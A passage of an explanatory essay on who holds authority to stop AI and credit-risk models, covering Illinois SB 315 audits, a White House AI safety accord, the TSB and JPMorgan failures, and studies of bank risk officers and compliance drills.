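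SB 315 is also the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes an annual "independent audit of compliance", starting on 1 January 2028. Developers write the frameworks they have to comply with, so a company with a weak framework could still pass its audit.

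On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee receives reports from the other three.

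The accord is the three lines model with the audit moved outside the company, and it has the same gap. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to "empower" the internal team and ensure that any problems found are fixed, but none of the four layers identifies who can halt a training run or refuse a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

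| Rule | What it asks about authority | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Clear roles, and challengers with influence | Issued in April 2026, not binding |
| NIST framework | Documented roles, and responsibility for deactivation | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assigned responsibilities and authorities | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers who can override and stop, and a duty to suspend | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
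| EU code of practice | Separate people to oversee, own, monitor and audit severe risks | Voluntary, though the duties behind it have bound developers since August 2025 |
| UK Senior Managers regime | A named manager who must take reasonable steps | Binding and in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework covering internal governance, and outside audits | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
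| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

Only the British regime currently combines a named person, a legal duty and a personal penalty, and it covers financial firms alone.

### One named owner or several

A named owner can be held personally responsible when a system fails. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank checked them well enough.

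Several companies contributed to the failure at TSB, as was also the case in the security tests that Irregular ran for four laboratories. But at TSB, checking was clearly Abarca's job. He had a duty to find out, so not knowing was a poor excuse. The fine came five years later and did not help the customers, so the case for personal penalties depends on other managers reading about it and checking more carefully.

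A single owner is also responsible for duties that nobody thought to assign. At the hypothetical bank, no one had the task of reading the data supplier's notices. If the bank had split responsibility for the model among five people, each with a list of duties, that task would have been on nobody's list, but a single owner would have been responsible for it anyway.

The best argument for spreading ownership is that no single person knows enough. The head of consumer lending knows the borrowers, the validators know where the model is weak, and an engineer knows that this week's income file looks odd. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning would place each decision near the knowledge it needs. Another argument is that an owner who works 40 hours a week is off duty 76% of the time, while the model still rejects applicants at night.

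The manager who brought a model into the bank may be the person least willing to stop it. Her bonus could depend on the savings, and admitting a fault means admitting her part in bringing the model in. If only she has the authority to stop it, it will keep running for as long as she is unwilling to act. And if the bank holds her responsible for a data feed that she can't see or change, she will take the blame for somebody else's work.

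Much of this dispute goes away once people discuss particular decisions instead of who owns a system. Nobody defends being vague about who can suspend the credit model. The bank lets either the owner or the model-risk team suspend it, so one worried person can stop the refusals. Only the committee can restart it, which prevents one impatient person from resuming them. The bank still needs one named person to handle the duties that no list includes and to take the board's call when something goes wrong. That person needs to be senior enough to get responses from other departments.

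### Evidence from bank risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) provides the best-known evidence that a risk officer's standing affects results. It covers 72 listed US banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

From company filings, they built an index of six signs that a bank took risk management seriously:

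- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he was among the five best-paid executives
- how his pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average.

The measure of danger was tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

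Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the next year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly a typical difference between banks, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks and 13.2% lower tail risk in comparisons of the same bank over time. These percentages are relative, so for an average bad-day loss of 4.7%, they correspond to losses of about 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

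A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without either causing the other. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of constant caution, but not of a change in attitude after a bad year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the 1998 Russian financial crisis to predict each bank's later risk management index. The predicted index was also associated with lower tail risk. They conclude that changes in attitude can't explain the whole result, but admit that the effects of attitude and risk management are very hard to separate.

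Some of their other results are weaker. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay, the closest measure they had of personal power, nor the quality of the board's oversight alone had a significant link with tail risk. Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities in the crisis, but this link disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size, so it isn't clear which dangers the strong risk officers prevented.

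The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger US banks to have a risk committee on the board. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) finds that banks forced to adopt one did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily before the law had lower risk, especially if the committee had more expertise.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks just below the law's size limits of $10 billion and $50 billion with banks just above them. Neither a risk committee nor a chief risk officer had a causal effect on risk near those limits. Risk did fall after the law passed, but for some other reason. The comparison is strong, but it applies to banks near the limits and might not hold for a very large bank with a large trading business.

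Some evidence suggests that a risk officer can even make things worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, argues that banks' use of new and risky derivatives rose sharply after they appointed chief risk officers. The derivatives appealed to these officers because they wanted the best return for a given risk. Managers on the trading desks also policed themselves less once someone else was in charge of risk. The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to an announcement by the University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked.

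These studies overlap in period with Ellul and Yerramilli's and partly contradict it. The findings may differ because banks that want to limit risk give their risk officer real power, while those that want to satisfy a regulator appoint one without it. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the second possibility as the main alternative to their hypothesis. But the same results would appear if cautious banks tended to set up risk committees and the committees had no effect. Either way, the research gives little support to the idea that an organisation becomes safer just by appointing someone to a risk post.

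It is an even weaker guide to AI. The index covers pay, rank and meetings, but none of its six components measures whether risk managers have the right to refuse anything. Tail risk measures shareholders' losses, while the people an AI system harms are often customers. For example, the hypothetical bank could reduce its losses by refusing more applicants, including many who would have repaid.

For a comparable study of AI governance, researchers would need to know who could stop each system. Companies don't have to report this, although they do have to report their top executives' pay. The incident studies come nearest, but they rely on news reports that rarely mention who had authority. SB 315 may help a little because, according to LegiScan's summary, it includes a requirement to publish audit results. But very few AI developers earn $500 million a year, so researchers would have perhaps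 a dozen companies to compare.

### When controls become paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has a gloomier explanation of why mandated controls disappoint. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argued that auditors had shifted from examining an organisation's work to examining its systems of control, which are easier to inspect because they leave documents. People respond by producing better documents. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) he added that professionals who fear blame start to manage the risk to themselves. At the bank, a nervous validator might attach 40 caveats to a report to protect himself if the model later failed, and readers could easily miss the one about missing incomes.

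The White House accord illustrates Power's argument. Only its first layer deals with the models' behaviour, and the other three check whether the first works or receive reports about it.

JPMorgan Chase had most of the steps in the credit-model example when its London traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012. In January of that year, their office was over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. The bank's reviewers approved a new model for calculating value at risk, which cut the estimate by about half and put the office back under its limit.

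JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. A US Senate investigation counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers dismissed the warnings or raised the limits, and nobody used the bank's review, approval, limits or alerts to make the traders stop.

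Power's critique is hard to test, because a validation report that nobody read looks the same as one that changed somebody's mind. Stulz and colleagues found in interviews that risk committees actively monitored management rather than simply approving its proposals, which counts partly against him. But they also found that tasks required by regulators limited this monitoring, which is close to what Power would have predicted.

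Risk managers can reply that an organisation can rehearse the use of authority and measure how long it takes. The bank could feed its model invented applications with missing incomes at two on a Sunday morning, while the owner is on holiday, and time the response. It would learn more from this than from a certificate. Suppose the alert takes 2 hours, the wait for the owner takes the full 24, and IT needs another 6 to suspend refusals. In those 32 hours, the May fault would have caused about 69 refusals. Cutting the wait to 4 hours would have prevented about 43 of them.

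British regulators already require a similar test for service outages. Under their rules on operational resilience, banks and insurers must decide how long customers could tolerate losing an important service, and test whether they could restore it within that time in a severe disruption. In May, however, the credit model kept running all day while refusing the wrong people. A drill for AI therefore has to test how quickly staff can withdraw a running system from a department that wants to keep it.

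Staff can get good at drills, as at anything that is measured. The head of consumer lending loses nothing by stopping the model for an exercise on a quiet Sunday, but she might lose a bonus if she stops it for a week because she suspects a problem. The bank should therefore also count what happens outside drills: how many models its validators refused or restricted last year, how often the chief executive overruled the committee, and how many requests for a pause were turned down. If the validators have passed 200 models in a row, the board might ask whether they feel able to refuse one.
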